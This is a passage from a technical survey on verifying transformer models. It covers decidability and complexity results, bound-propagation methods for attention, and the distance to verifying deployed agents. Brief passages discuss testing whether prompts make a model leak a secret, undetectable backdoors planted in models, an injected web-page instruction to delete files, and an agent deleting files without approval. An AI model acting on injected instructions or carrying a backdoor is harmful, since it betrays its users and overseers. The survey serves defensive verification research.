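Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of transformer encoders in which each position can attend to both earlier and later positions. These encoders use hard attention that averages over ties, and a small ReLU network helps compute the attention scores. The encoding of position i contains i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. It has a finite set of tile types and rules for which tiles may stand next to each other in a row and which may stand above each other. The tiles form a triangle with one tile in row 1, two in row 2, and so on. The problem is to decide whether there is a triangle of some size that obeys the rules, starts with one given tile and ends with another. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because the rows can represent a Turing machine's tape at successive moments.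 The rules then force each row to follow from the previous one by the machine's instructions, so a finished triangle exists only if the machine halts.

The transformer receives the tiles as a text, row by row:

| Row | Positions in the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Row r ends at position 1 + 2 + … + r, so the sums in the position codes mark the ends of the rows. The first two layers use these sums to compute each tile's row and column.

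The third layer checks the rules. The right-hand neighbour of a tile at position k is at position k + 1. If the tile is in row r, the tile in the same column of the next row is at position k + r. For example, the tile at position 5 is the second in row 3, and position 5 + 3 = 8 holds the second tile in row 4. Attention can find this tile by giving each position j the score

−|k + r − j|

which is 0 at the right position and negative everywhere else. A query and a key can produce k + r − j as their product, and the ReLU network turns this into an absolute value. After attention has retrieved the neighbour, a feed-forward network looks up whether the rules allow the pair. The fourth layer lets the last position find out whether any check failed.

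The transformer accepts exactly the valid triangles, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the halting problem. The input already contains a complete record of the Turing machine's run, so the transformer only has to check it. Four layers are enough to check a record of any length, because the transformer only needs to compare each tile with its neighbours. Fixing the transformer's depth therefore doesn't make the question decidable. Limiting it to logarithmic precision doesn't either, because the numbers in the construction grow only polynomially with the length of the text.

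### Limits on length and precision

If the input can have at most n tokens, satisfiability is decidable because a verifier can in principle try every input. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that this bounded problem is NP-complete if running time is measured against n itself, because a single run of the transformer can confirm a correct guess. It is NEXPTIME-complete if running time is measured against the number of binary digits needed to write n. A limit of 200,000 tokens takes only 18 binary digits to write, and each further digit doubles the maximum input length.

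A deployed model has a fixed context window, so the bounded problem is the relevant one. This problem is in NP when its size is measured by the number of tokens in the window. Verifying an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete, so in terms of complexity class, verifying one decoding step of a deployed model is no harder than verifying the networks that existing verifiers handle, though the deployed model is vastly larger.

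Fixed precision makes the problem decidable even without a limit on length. If the position codes also repeat, attention can make only a limited number of distinctions, so any long enough accepted input contains a stretch whose removal doesn't change the answer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this to prove that if such a transformer accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. Searching all inputs up to that length therefore decides the problem, which puts it in NEXPTIME.

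They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard at fixed precision if the position codes can be arbitrary. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, whereas NP-hardness would rule one out only if P and NP differ.

### Counting to a doubly exponential number

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique hard attention, which retrieves exactly one position. If several positions tie for the highest score, it takes either the first or the last. The model has no position codes, but masking can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) explains that an algorithm can convert any such transformer into a finite automaton that accepts the same texts, so emptiness is decidable, although the automaton can be enormous.

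To see why, consider a transformer that accepts only texts of this form, where each x is a letter:

0000 x # 0001 x # 0010 x # … # 1111 x #

At each #, attention retrieves the nearest earlier # and the four bits before it. A feed-forward network then checks that the current number is one higher than the retrieved number. The transformer also checks that the text begins with 0000 and ends with 1111. Every accepted text has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20 bits instead of four, the transformer is only slightly larger, but the shortest text it accepts has about 23 million symbols.

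Bergsträßer and colleagues then use such a text as one row of a grid. Each tile carries its column number in binary, so N bits give a row of 2ᴺ tiles. To compare a tile with its neighbour in the previous row, the transformer attends to the most recent tile with the same column number. A small transformer can therefore check the run of a Turing machine with 2ᴺ tape cells. If the machine counts in binary on its tape from all zeros to all ones, the run takes at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ steps. For N = 10 this is about 10³⁰⁸, and the shortest accepted text is even longer because it records every step.

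The grid shows that emptiness is at least as hard as any problem a Turing machine can solve with exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that exponential memory is enough, by translating the transformer into a temporal-logic formula of at most exponential size. Emptiness is therefore EXPSPACE-complete. So is deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts, which someone might do to check that a compressed model still behaves like the original.

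The construction depends on retrieving the most recent match. If every layer attends backwards and breaks ties by choosing the earliest match, the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other restrictions that prevent a transformer from encoding large counters, since these could reduce the computation needed for verification.

### The size of an equivalent recurrent network

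The doubly exponential counter shows that some transformers have no recurrent equivalent of similar size. A verifier therefore cannot always convert a transformer into a recurrent policy of similar size and then use the methods for recurrent policies.

A finite automaton never visits the same state twice while reading the shortest text it accepts, because cutting out the part between the two visits would give a shorter accepted text. An automaton equivalent to the counting transformer therefore needs at least about 2 to the power 2ᴺ states. A recurrent network with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so an equivalent one needs at least about 2ᴺ bits. For N = 40 that is more than a trillion bits, or about 137 gigabytes, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N. The same bound applies to state-space models.

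A recurrent network has to store everything it may need later in its hidden state, which here means one entry for each column of the previous row. The transformer doesn't need this memory because it keeps the text and can attend to earlier parts of it. A hidden state that could replace an agent's context might therefore have to be exponentially larger than the transformer that reads that context.

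Some recurrent networks can't be converted into transformers with unique hard attention and masking. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory to track whether the number of a's so far is even, but these transformers can't compute this parity at any size. Recurrent networks at fixed precision can recognise every language that a finite automaton can, which is more than these transformers can recognise. For some languages that both can recognise, though, the transformers are far more compact.

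### Softmax attention

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange leave open whether their undecidability result also holds for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for softmax transformers with only two attention layers. These transformers have neither position codes nor masking, so their answer depends only on how often each token occurs.

That is enough because averaging can multiply. Take the text aaabb followed by an end marker, which makes six positions. If attention gives every position the same weight, the first layer can compute the proportion of a's, 3/6 = ½, and store it at every position. A ReLU network then keeps this value where the token is b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere, using

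ReLU(½ − (1 − v))

where v is 1 for b and 0 for any other token. The second layer averages again and gets (½ + ½)/6 = 1/6, which equals (3 × 2)/6². Apart from the factor 6², this is the number of a's multiplied by the number of b's.

A transformer can test whether its token counts solve a polynomial equation. For x² = 2y² + 1, it would accept a text with three a's and two b's, since 9 = 8 + 1. Asking whether it accepts at least one text is then the same as asking whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can solve it for all polynomial equations. Two layers are enough for this test because every such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations. The undecidability result does not hold for a single layer.

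Precision still matters, because the transformer has to distinguish ever smaller fractions as the text gets longer. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) locates the boundary of decidability more exactly with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts. For example, a program can accept a text if it contains more a's than b's. C-RASP is as powerful as transformers with logarithmic precision inside attention and fixed precision everywhere else. Emptiness is already undecidable for C-RASP programs of depth two, in which one count can depend on the result of another.

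If the precision inside attention is fixed as well, transformers are only as powerful as a fragment of C-RASP that Yang and colleagues call positive. A positive program can require a text to contain at least three a's, but it can't subtract one count from another, so it can't compare the number of a's with the number of b's in texts of every length. Emptiness is decidable for this fragment, and the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long in the size of the program or transformer.

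This weakens the comparison with recurrent networks. The argument that an equivalent recurrent network must be exponentially larger relies on a transformer whose shortest accepted text is doubly exponentially long. Yang and colleagues' bound rules this out for softmax attention at fixed precision, so the argument does not apply there. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of these transformers to future work.

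| Transformer | Precision | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention with ties averaged, expressive scores | Unlimited or logarithmic | Undecidable |
| The same, at most n tokens | Unlimited or logarithmic | NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if n is in binary |
| Arbitrary position codes | Fixed | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention with masking | Fixed or unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
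| Softmax, two layers, no position codes or masking | Logarithmic or unlimited | Undecidable |
| C-RASP, depth two | Fixed outside attention, logarithmic inside | Undecidable |

Yang and colleagues' results also show when testing can prove two programs equivalent. A tester needs a computable length N such that any two programs of a given size that agree on every text up to length N agree on all texts. Such an N exists exactly when equivalence is decidable, so there is none for C-RASP in general. For positive programs, N is exponential in the size of the program, so the number of texts to test is doubly exponential.

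*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of texts the tester needs. It shows that repetitive texts are enough, such as a million a's followed by one b, which compresses to a few symbols. The compressed texts have polynomial length, so the tester needs only exponentially many of them. This also works for C-RASP programs of depth one.

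### Certifying a limited set of prompts

An engineer might want a guarantee only for prompts up to a certain length. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask whether any prompt from a fixed set makes a model reveal a secret. Anyone who has a leaking prompt can demonstrate the leak by running the model. Deciding whether no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, where co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The result covers models that choose tokens deterministically and generate answers of limited length.

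If the model samples its tokens and the guarantee allows a small probability of leaking, the problem is probably harder still. A verifier then has to consider every prompt and, for each one, add up the probabilities of the random choices that lead to a leak.

The structure of the attention layers can make certification much easier. Suppose all layers but the last attend only to short windows of neighbouring tokens, and the last has a single head that attends to the whole text. The head's output is then a ratio of two sums whose terms each depend on only a few neighbouring tokens. An algorithm can find the worst prompt by working through the text from left to right and keeping the worst result for each possible recent window. This takes polynomial time if the windows are short enough, the vocabulary is fixed and a linear comparison of the head's output decides between two tokens.

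With two global layers, certification is co-NP-complete even if each has only one head. The first layer can make every token's contribution depend on tokens anywhere in the text, so the left-to-right method no longer works. Current language models have many layers of global attention, so they fall outside the easy case.

If a set of prompts is small enough, one can run them all. Feng and Stiller trained two Qwen3 models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and to refuse to reveal them. They built prompts from four parts with eight options each, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret, and ran all of them for 48 combinations of secret and trained model. When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 combinations leaked the secret on at least one prompt.

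Testing a random sample of 256 prompts would find no leak in 41 percent of those 30 combinations, on average. If only one prompt leaks, a tester would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. One combination leaked when the server processed prompts in groups of eight but not when it processed them singly, so even an exhaustive check is valid only for the way the model ran during that check.

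### Verifying transformer programs

Undecidability doesn't prevent a tool from succeeding on many individual cases. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. One of their examples is a program that recognises correctly nested brackets. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and records a violation wherever there are more closing than opening ones. It accepts if the two counts are equal at the end and there has been no violation. On the text [ ] ] [ it computes the following values:

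| Bracket | Opening so far | Closing so far | Violation here | Accept if the text ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| ] | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| [ | 2 | 2 | No | No |

The verifier translates the program into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems in which a variable can refer to its own previous value. A count over the whole past becomes a running total:

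countₜ = countₜ₋₁ + (1 if the condition holds at t, otherwise 0)

The translation replaces attention with recurrence, so the program has a fixed number of variables and updates them once per token. These variables are like the memory of a recurrent policy, except that the counts can grow without limit. Kind 2, an existing model checker for Lustre, can then try to prove that a property holds for texts of every length, or to find a text that violates it.

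Jiang, Hague and colleagues combined the verifier with a random search for programs. In one test, the search had to find a small program equivalent to a given one, and the verifier returned a counterexample after each wrong attempt. The search succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within the 300-second limit, and verification took roughly two to four seconds per round. For the bracket language, a search that used only 1,000 labelled examples produced an incorrect program that was still 99.5 percent accurate on held-out texts. With the verifier's counterexamples, the search found a provably correct program after 21 rounds.

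The tool's failures included bracket languages with nesting limits of 3 and 12, although it succeeded with a limit of 2. All of these programs are tiny, and the search finds them from examples without using a transformer. Jiang, Hague and colleagues know of no method that extracts a C-RASP program from a trained network, so a proof about such a program cannot establish anything for certain about a network that learned the same task. They leave chain of thought to future work.

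### Worst-case hardness and trained models

The hardness proofs use transformers with hand-chosen weights, and training might never produce anything similar. Parity is the standard example. Lin and Barcelo point out that a softmax transformer with suitable position codes can compute it, yet training hardly ever produces one that does. This is likely because changing any single letter of the input changes the answer. It is also unclear whether training can produce the compact counters in Bergsträßer and colleagues' proof.

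The multiplication in the softmax proof looks easier to learn. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The models were right at least 99 percent of the time on texts of up to 500 letters, and between 94 and 97 percent of the time on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can find approximate versions of such rules, but the undecidability proof requires exact arithmetic at every length.

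Some evidence suggests that transformers mostly learn tasks on the decidable side of the boundary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) treats it as well established that transformers trained on short texts also do well on longer ones if a fixed-precision transformer can do the task. The size of the required program matters too. Zetzsche and colleagues discuss the task of recognising texts with an even number of a's and no more than 50 a's. A positive C-RASP program can do this, but transformers trained on short texts still fail on longer ones. The program's size grows polynomially with the limit, which is 50 here. The size of a program that only checks for more than 50 a's grows logarithmically with the limit, and transformers learn that task much better.

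This gives a verifier some reason to expect simple structure in what a transformer has learned. But the evidence comes from artificial languages with a few symbols, and a language model with billions of parameters may have learned many such rules at once. Even if a problem is decidable, an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the model is useless for a model that large. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the relation between the formal results and the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

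The worst case matters more when someone may have sabotaged the model. Feng and Stiller cite research showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test detects, and a transformer a backdoor that nobody can trigger without the key. A verifier meant to protect against a dishonest supplier therefore can't assume that ordinary training produced the weights.

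The theorems therefore rule out a general verifier that is sound, complete and always finishes for the undecidable classes, but they don't predict much about a particular model. Incomplete numerical methods could still work, as could architectures designed to be easier to verify, like the one with short windows and a single global head. Positive results of this kind are still rare, and Bollig's lecture notes call general decidability results for transformers a crucial area for future research.

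### From one decoding step to a run

Except for Feng and Stiller's general result, these theorems all concern the output of a single pass over a given text. A negative answer to a satisfiability question can still be very useful for verifying an agent. If no context makes the model produce a certain token, the model won't produce it in a run of any length, and the verifier can establish this without unrolling any runs.

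Such strong claims are usually false. A model that never produces the token for "delete" can't repeat the word when a user asks it to. Realistic properties depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the user has approved the deletion. A satisfiability solver might then return a context in which the model deletes files without approval. But the agent could never reach that context if the model would not have written the earlier tokens. Verifiers for recurrent policies have the same problem with memories that no history could produce. To exclude such contexts, a verifier needs an invariant, and checking each candidate invariant means solving another satisfiability problem.

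## Bounding what a trained transformer can output

The hardness proofs cover every transformer of a given kind and often every input, but an engineer usually has one trained model and can limit the question to far fewer inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review as negative. The model is robust on this review if no small change to the text alters the label. To prove this, a verifier computes a lower bound on the score for "negative" minus the score for "positive" over all the allowed changes. If the bound is above zero, the label can't change. The same calculation could show that a language model with greedy decoding always picks the same next token. Most verifiers of this kind are sound but incomplete, so a bound below zero doesn't show whether the label can change.

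### Why the ReLU encoding does not fit attention

The MILP encoding for recurrent policies is exact only if every operation is piecewise linear. Attention is not, because it multiplies quantities that depend on the input. The score of a position is the product of a query and a key, and the layer multiplies the resulting weight by a value vector. If the text changes, all of these may change. No finite number of linear pieces can exactly reproduce a product of two variables.

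Softmax uses exponentials and a division. Bollig calls it a global activation function because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs, whereas a ReLU acts on one number at a time. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This requires squares, a square root and another division. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) verifies networks including vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. Besides ReLUs, these transformers contain products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials, and a verifier needs bounds for each.

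### An attention head with two keys

A small example shows how much precision each operation costs. Let t stand for the change to the input, which can be anything between −1 and 1. The head has one query and two keys, and only the first key and its value depend on t:

q = 1 + t, k₁ = 1 − t, v₁ = t, k₂ = 0, v₂ = 0

The scores are s₁ = q × k₁ = 1 − t² and s₂ = 0. The first key's weight is p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + 1), and the output is p₁ × t. The output reaches its maximum of 0.5 at t = 1, where both scores are 0 and each key gets half the weight.

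Interval arithmetic gives a much higher bound. Both q and k₁ lie between 0 and 2, so it bounds their product between 0 and 4. The true maximum is 1, because q reaches 2 only when k₁ is 0. With the looser range, e^s₁ lies between 1 and 54.6, and the denominator between 2 and 55.6. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives a weight of up to 27.3, although a softmax weight cannot exceed 1. Since v₁ is at most 1, the bound on the output is also 27.3.

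Most of this error disappears if the verifier rewrites the weight as 1 / (1 + e^−s₁), where the score appears only once. This lowers the bound to 0.98. With the exact score range of 0 to 1, it would fall to 0.73. The remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.5 arises because separate ranges allow the weight and the value to be at their highest at the same time, although the weight is highest at t = 0 and the value is highest at t = 1.

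*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact maximum or minimum output of a head with K keys when each score has its own range and the values are fixed. The output is largest when the keys with the highest values have their scores at their upper limits and the rest have theirs at their lower limits. Once the keys are sorted by value, trying every possible cut-off between the two groups takes only K + 1 calculations. The paper also proves that no method can find a tighter bound from the score ranges alone, so 0.73 is the tightest such bound in the example. Any improvement has to use the connection between the score and the value.

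### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves part of that connection. It encloses each quantity between two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. For a product xy where x is at least l and y is at most u, the expression (x − l)(u − y) is never negative. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ ux + ly − lu

which is linear in x and y. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, used such bounds in the first method for verifying transformers. Straight lines also enclose the exponentials and the reciprocals, and a division becomes a multiplication by a reciprocal.

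The verifier then substitutes each layer's linear functions into those of the next layer, working back from the output to the input. Attention makes this slow, because every position depends on every other. Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore work forwards through the attention layers and express the bounds directly in terms of the words that may change. On small test models, their method took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 180, and the bounds were almost as tight.

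Their main models classified the sentiment of short texts and had up to three layers, with four attention heads each and vectors of 256 numbers. They left the division by the standard deviation out of layer normalisation because it loosened the bounds and hardly affected accuracy. They let one word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the input, move anywhere within a ball around its original value. The table gives the average certified radius for reviews from the website Yelp. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label, which they found by trying every word in the vocabulary.

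| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the interval result by a factor of several hundred or more, and the linear result by a factor of two or three. At three layers, linear relaxation certified 7 percent of the distance to the nearest harmful word. On a second dataset, of film reviews, it certified 29 percent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues did not attempt BERT, then a widely used language model, because they judged it too hard to bound tightly.

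The bound on a product has since improved. In the two-key example, the formula above gives q × k₁ ≤ 2q, and exchanging the roles of the two factors gives q × k₁ ≤ 2k₁. Either bound alone still allows a score of 4, but their average, q + k₁, is always 2 because q = 1 + t and k₁ = 1 − t. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) automate the choice of weights for such averages. The smaller of two bounds a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so existing techniques for bounding a ReLU can find a good weighted average for each product. They tested this method on 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. On most tasks it was more precise than the 2020 method, but somewhat slower.

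### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same input share its noise term, so x − x is exactly 0. In the two-key example, t is a noise term and the score is 1 − t². The square is not linear, but it lies between 0 and 1, so it can be replaced with ½ + ½n, where n is a new noise term. The score is then ½ − ½n, which gives the exact range of 0 to 1. In general, the replacement loses precision because n keeps no connection with t.

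*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes to balls around embeddings. The paper's tool, DeepT, certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than those of earlier methods. It was also the first to certify long texts against an attacker who could replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

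### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and bounds each one, as Lin and Hong's verifier does for recurrent networks. In the two-key example, splitting the range of t at 0 reduces the interval bound on the score from 4 to 2, and splitting each half again reduces it to 1.5. Splitting also limits the error from pairing a weight with the wrong value.

A ReLU has a natural split point at zero, but a product or an exponential has none. GenBaB, the method of Shi, Jin and colleagues, calculates in advance where to split each kind of function so that the linear bounds on both sides are as tight as possible. During verification, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound and chooses a promising one.

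The experiments used vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six heads, trained on small colour photographs in ten classes. Every pixel value could change by up to 1/255, and the time limit was 300 seconds per image. The test set excluded images that a simple linear method could already certify and images on which an attack had succeeded.

| Layers, heads | Images left | DeepT | Linear bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
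|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Branching was clearly worth the extra computation, but nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs. Splitting the products and exponentials increased the number of images verified by only one or two per model. The test set also makes DeepT look worse than it is, because it excluded images that were easy for any linear method.

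### How large the verified transformers are

α,β-CROWN, the tool that contains GenBaB, won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's transformer benchmark, which consists of two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads. Each pixel value again changes by at most 1/255. The designers deliberately made these networks small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by constants fixed during training and is therefore linear when the network is used. The two networks classify about 60 percent of unmodified images correctly. The competition also includes an image network without attention that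 has 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks change only a single pixel.

A better treatment of softmax helps on models of this size. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added their exact calculation to a linear verifier and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. With 16 patches per image and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of certified images rose from 20 to 78 percent when the task was to tell 0 from 1, and from 0.1 to 1.2 percent with all ten digits. On artificial data, the certified share fell from 18 percent with 4 keys to 0.7 percent with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. This is discouraging for language models, where a head may attend to thousands of tokens.

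In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) separately certifies each of the 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12) in GPT-2 small, a trained language model. The method adds a variable for every product of two unknown quantities, then places a joint constraint on the table of these products. The joint constraint excludes many combinations that no actual input could produce and preserves the link between where a head attends and what it reads there.

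The next table compares it with older methods for heads that attend to five tokens. Every token vector the head reads can change by the given share of its length. Each entry is the median amount by which the bound exceeds the largest output a search found, as a percentage of the output's actual range.

| Change allowed | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
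| 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

Trained heads are very sensitive. When each vector could change by 1 percent, the bounds for a typical head allowed some token's attention weight to vary by a factor of about 14. Computation time also grows quickly with the length of the text. One head took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens, 115 seconds with nine and 382 seconds with thirteen.

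Errors from a numerical solver can also make such a certificate unsound. On 230 of 60,154 problems in a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's supposed upper bound was lower than a value it should have covered. Ataei therefore recalculates every bound for GPT-2 so that it remains valid even if the solver's answer is slightly wrong.

Ataei also proves that the product of query and key makes a single head hard to verify. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time for many common input sets. If the query and a key both vary, with a separate range for each entry of their vectors, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method must therefore give noticeably loose bounds for some heads.

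Bounds become looser when they pass through a whole layer. Suppose a vector of 768 numbers can move by a distance of at most r. The squares of the changes add up to at most r², but a verifier that bounds each square separately has to allow r² for each, or 768r² in total. For the variance in GPT-2 small's layer normalisation, Ataei puts the overestimate at a factor of 767. This overestimate affects only the part of the result that depends on squares and products of the changes, which is small for tiny changes but grows faster than the linear part. Ataei measured this part for eight of GPT-2's layers, taken in pairs, and predicted that methods that bound one operation at a time would overestimate it by a median factor of 140. Linear relaxation was at least that loose wherever the changes were small enough to test the prediction.

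### What an input set for text should contain

A small change to every pixel of an image gives another image that a camera could have produced, but a small change to a word's embedding almost never gives the embedding of another word. A ball around the embedding of "good" is a continuous region, and only isolated points in it correspond to words. If the ball is too small to contain another word, the certificate covers no change that a user could type. If it is larger, the proof may fail because of a vector that can never occur as input.

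Certified radii still carry some information about a model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues used them to rank the words in film reviews by importance, assuming that a model is more sensitive to changes in the words that matter most. People rated each word's sentiment from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or very negative. The words with the smallest radii averaged only 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. The words that two simpler measures picked out averaged less than 0.57.

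Bounds are unnecessary when only one word changes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a verifier can check every replacement exactly by running the model 100,000 times, which is how Shi, Zhang and colleagues found the nearest harmful word. Checking two positions would take 10¹⁰ runs. Sound bounds become useful when several words can change at once, and a list of permitted substitutes for each word is then a more meaningful input set than a ball. A verifier can draw one region around the embeddings of all the substitutes for a word, though the region will again include vectors that belong to no word.

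For a single attention head, Ataei shows how to handle such lists exactly. With fixed scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the head's output is above some number λ exactly when

Σ e^sⱼ (vⱼ − λ) > 0

Once the query is fixed, each term in this sum depends on only one word. The algorithm can therefore choose the worst substitute for each word separately and then search for the highest λ that the sum allows. It repeats this for each substitute of the word that supplies the query. With 20 words and eight options for each, there are 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible texts, but the algorithm needs only about 1,200 attention scores.

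This works because the words vary independently. After one attention layer, the vector at each position depends on all the words before it, so the second layer can't treat the vectors separately. Feng and Stiller's certificates against leaks have the same problem at the second global attention layer.

Even a complete method for synonyms would cover little of what an agent reads. A web page can contain an unexpected sentence, such as an instruction to delete files, and synonym substitutions cannot turn a harmless page into that one. An inserted sentence also changes the number of tokens and shifts the positions of later ones, whereas these certificates assume a text of fixed length. A realistic input set might fix the format of a tool result and let certain fields vary, such as a date or a file name from a known list. The program around the model would then have to reject any result outside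 the set, because the proof would not cover it.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Bound propagation treats all weights alike, whatever the network has learned. Researchers who know how a model works can use that knowledge to shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this approach on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The models have one attention layer, no feed-forward network and no layer normalisation. The proofs give a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible lists, so they don't depend on choosing a region around an example.

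Suppose a simplified model reads four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, would give its exact accuracy. Suppose also that researchers explain the model's behavior by saying that its attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it. A proof can check the two parts of this explanation separately.

1. It computes the attention score for every pair of a final token and an attended token, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. If the largest number always scores at least 5 higher than any smaller one, it gets at least 98 percent of the attention weight.
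2. It computes what the head writes for each attended token, another 4,096 numbers. Suppose that attending to a number alone puts that answer at least 1 point ahead of every rival, and that no other token can favour a rival by more than 20 points. The correct answer then leads by at least 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58.

About 8,000 numbers are then enough to cover 16.8 million lists. In a real model, the gap between the scores of 41 and 42 might be too small to pass the first check. The proof has to count the affected lists as errors even if the model gets them right, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy.

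A shorter proof therefore usually gives a weaker guarantee. The explanation determines how tight a bound a proof of a given length can give, and Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of a bound can measure how faithfully an explanation describes the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general test. A verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation obtained by any method, and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. A good explanation makes the bound tight and the computation short. The paper also names two later studies that use compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

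Gross and colleagues identify the unexplained part of the weights as the main obstacle. A trained weight matrix matches the explanation only approximately, which leaves many small deviations with no visible pattern. Checking how they combine on each input would make the proof long again, so a short proof has to allow for the worst combined effect that their sizes permit. If 100 deviations of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically around 0.1, but the worst case is 1. These worst-case allowances accumulate from one part of the model to the next. Linear relaxation becomes loose for a similar reason, since it adds up worst cases that can't all occur together.

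Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the deviations typically do instead of assuming the worst. This might scale better, but the result would no longer be a proof. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies, even in a model this small.

### The distance to a deployed language model

None of these methods comes close to verifying the model inside a current agent. The complete transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and the proofs for GPT-2 small treat one head at a time, with at most 13 tokens if the query can change and 22 if it is fixed. An agent's context may hold 200,000 tokens. The model in the sentiment experiments chose between two labels, while a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, and a verifier must show that one token's score stays above all the others to prove that the greedy choice doesn't change.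 Compact proofs cover every input of the models they describe, but so far they need a simple task and a person who has worked out how the model performs it.

Nearly all of the certificates also cover only a single output. A sentiment classifier produces one label and stops, but an agent feeds every token it generates back into its context. To cover a whole trace, a verifier would need to bound each decoding step for every context the earlier steps could have produced.

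## How cost grows with the length of the trace

If an engineer fixes the prompt and every tool result and uses deterministic decoding, an agent can produce only one trace. The engineer can check whether that trace breaks a rule by running the agent, which takes one decoding step per token. Verification takes much more computation when one proof has to cover many traces. This happens when the prompt may vary, the tools may return different results, or the model may draw its tokens at random.

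### Checking a single trace

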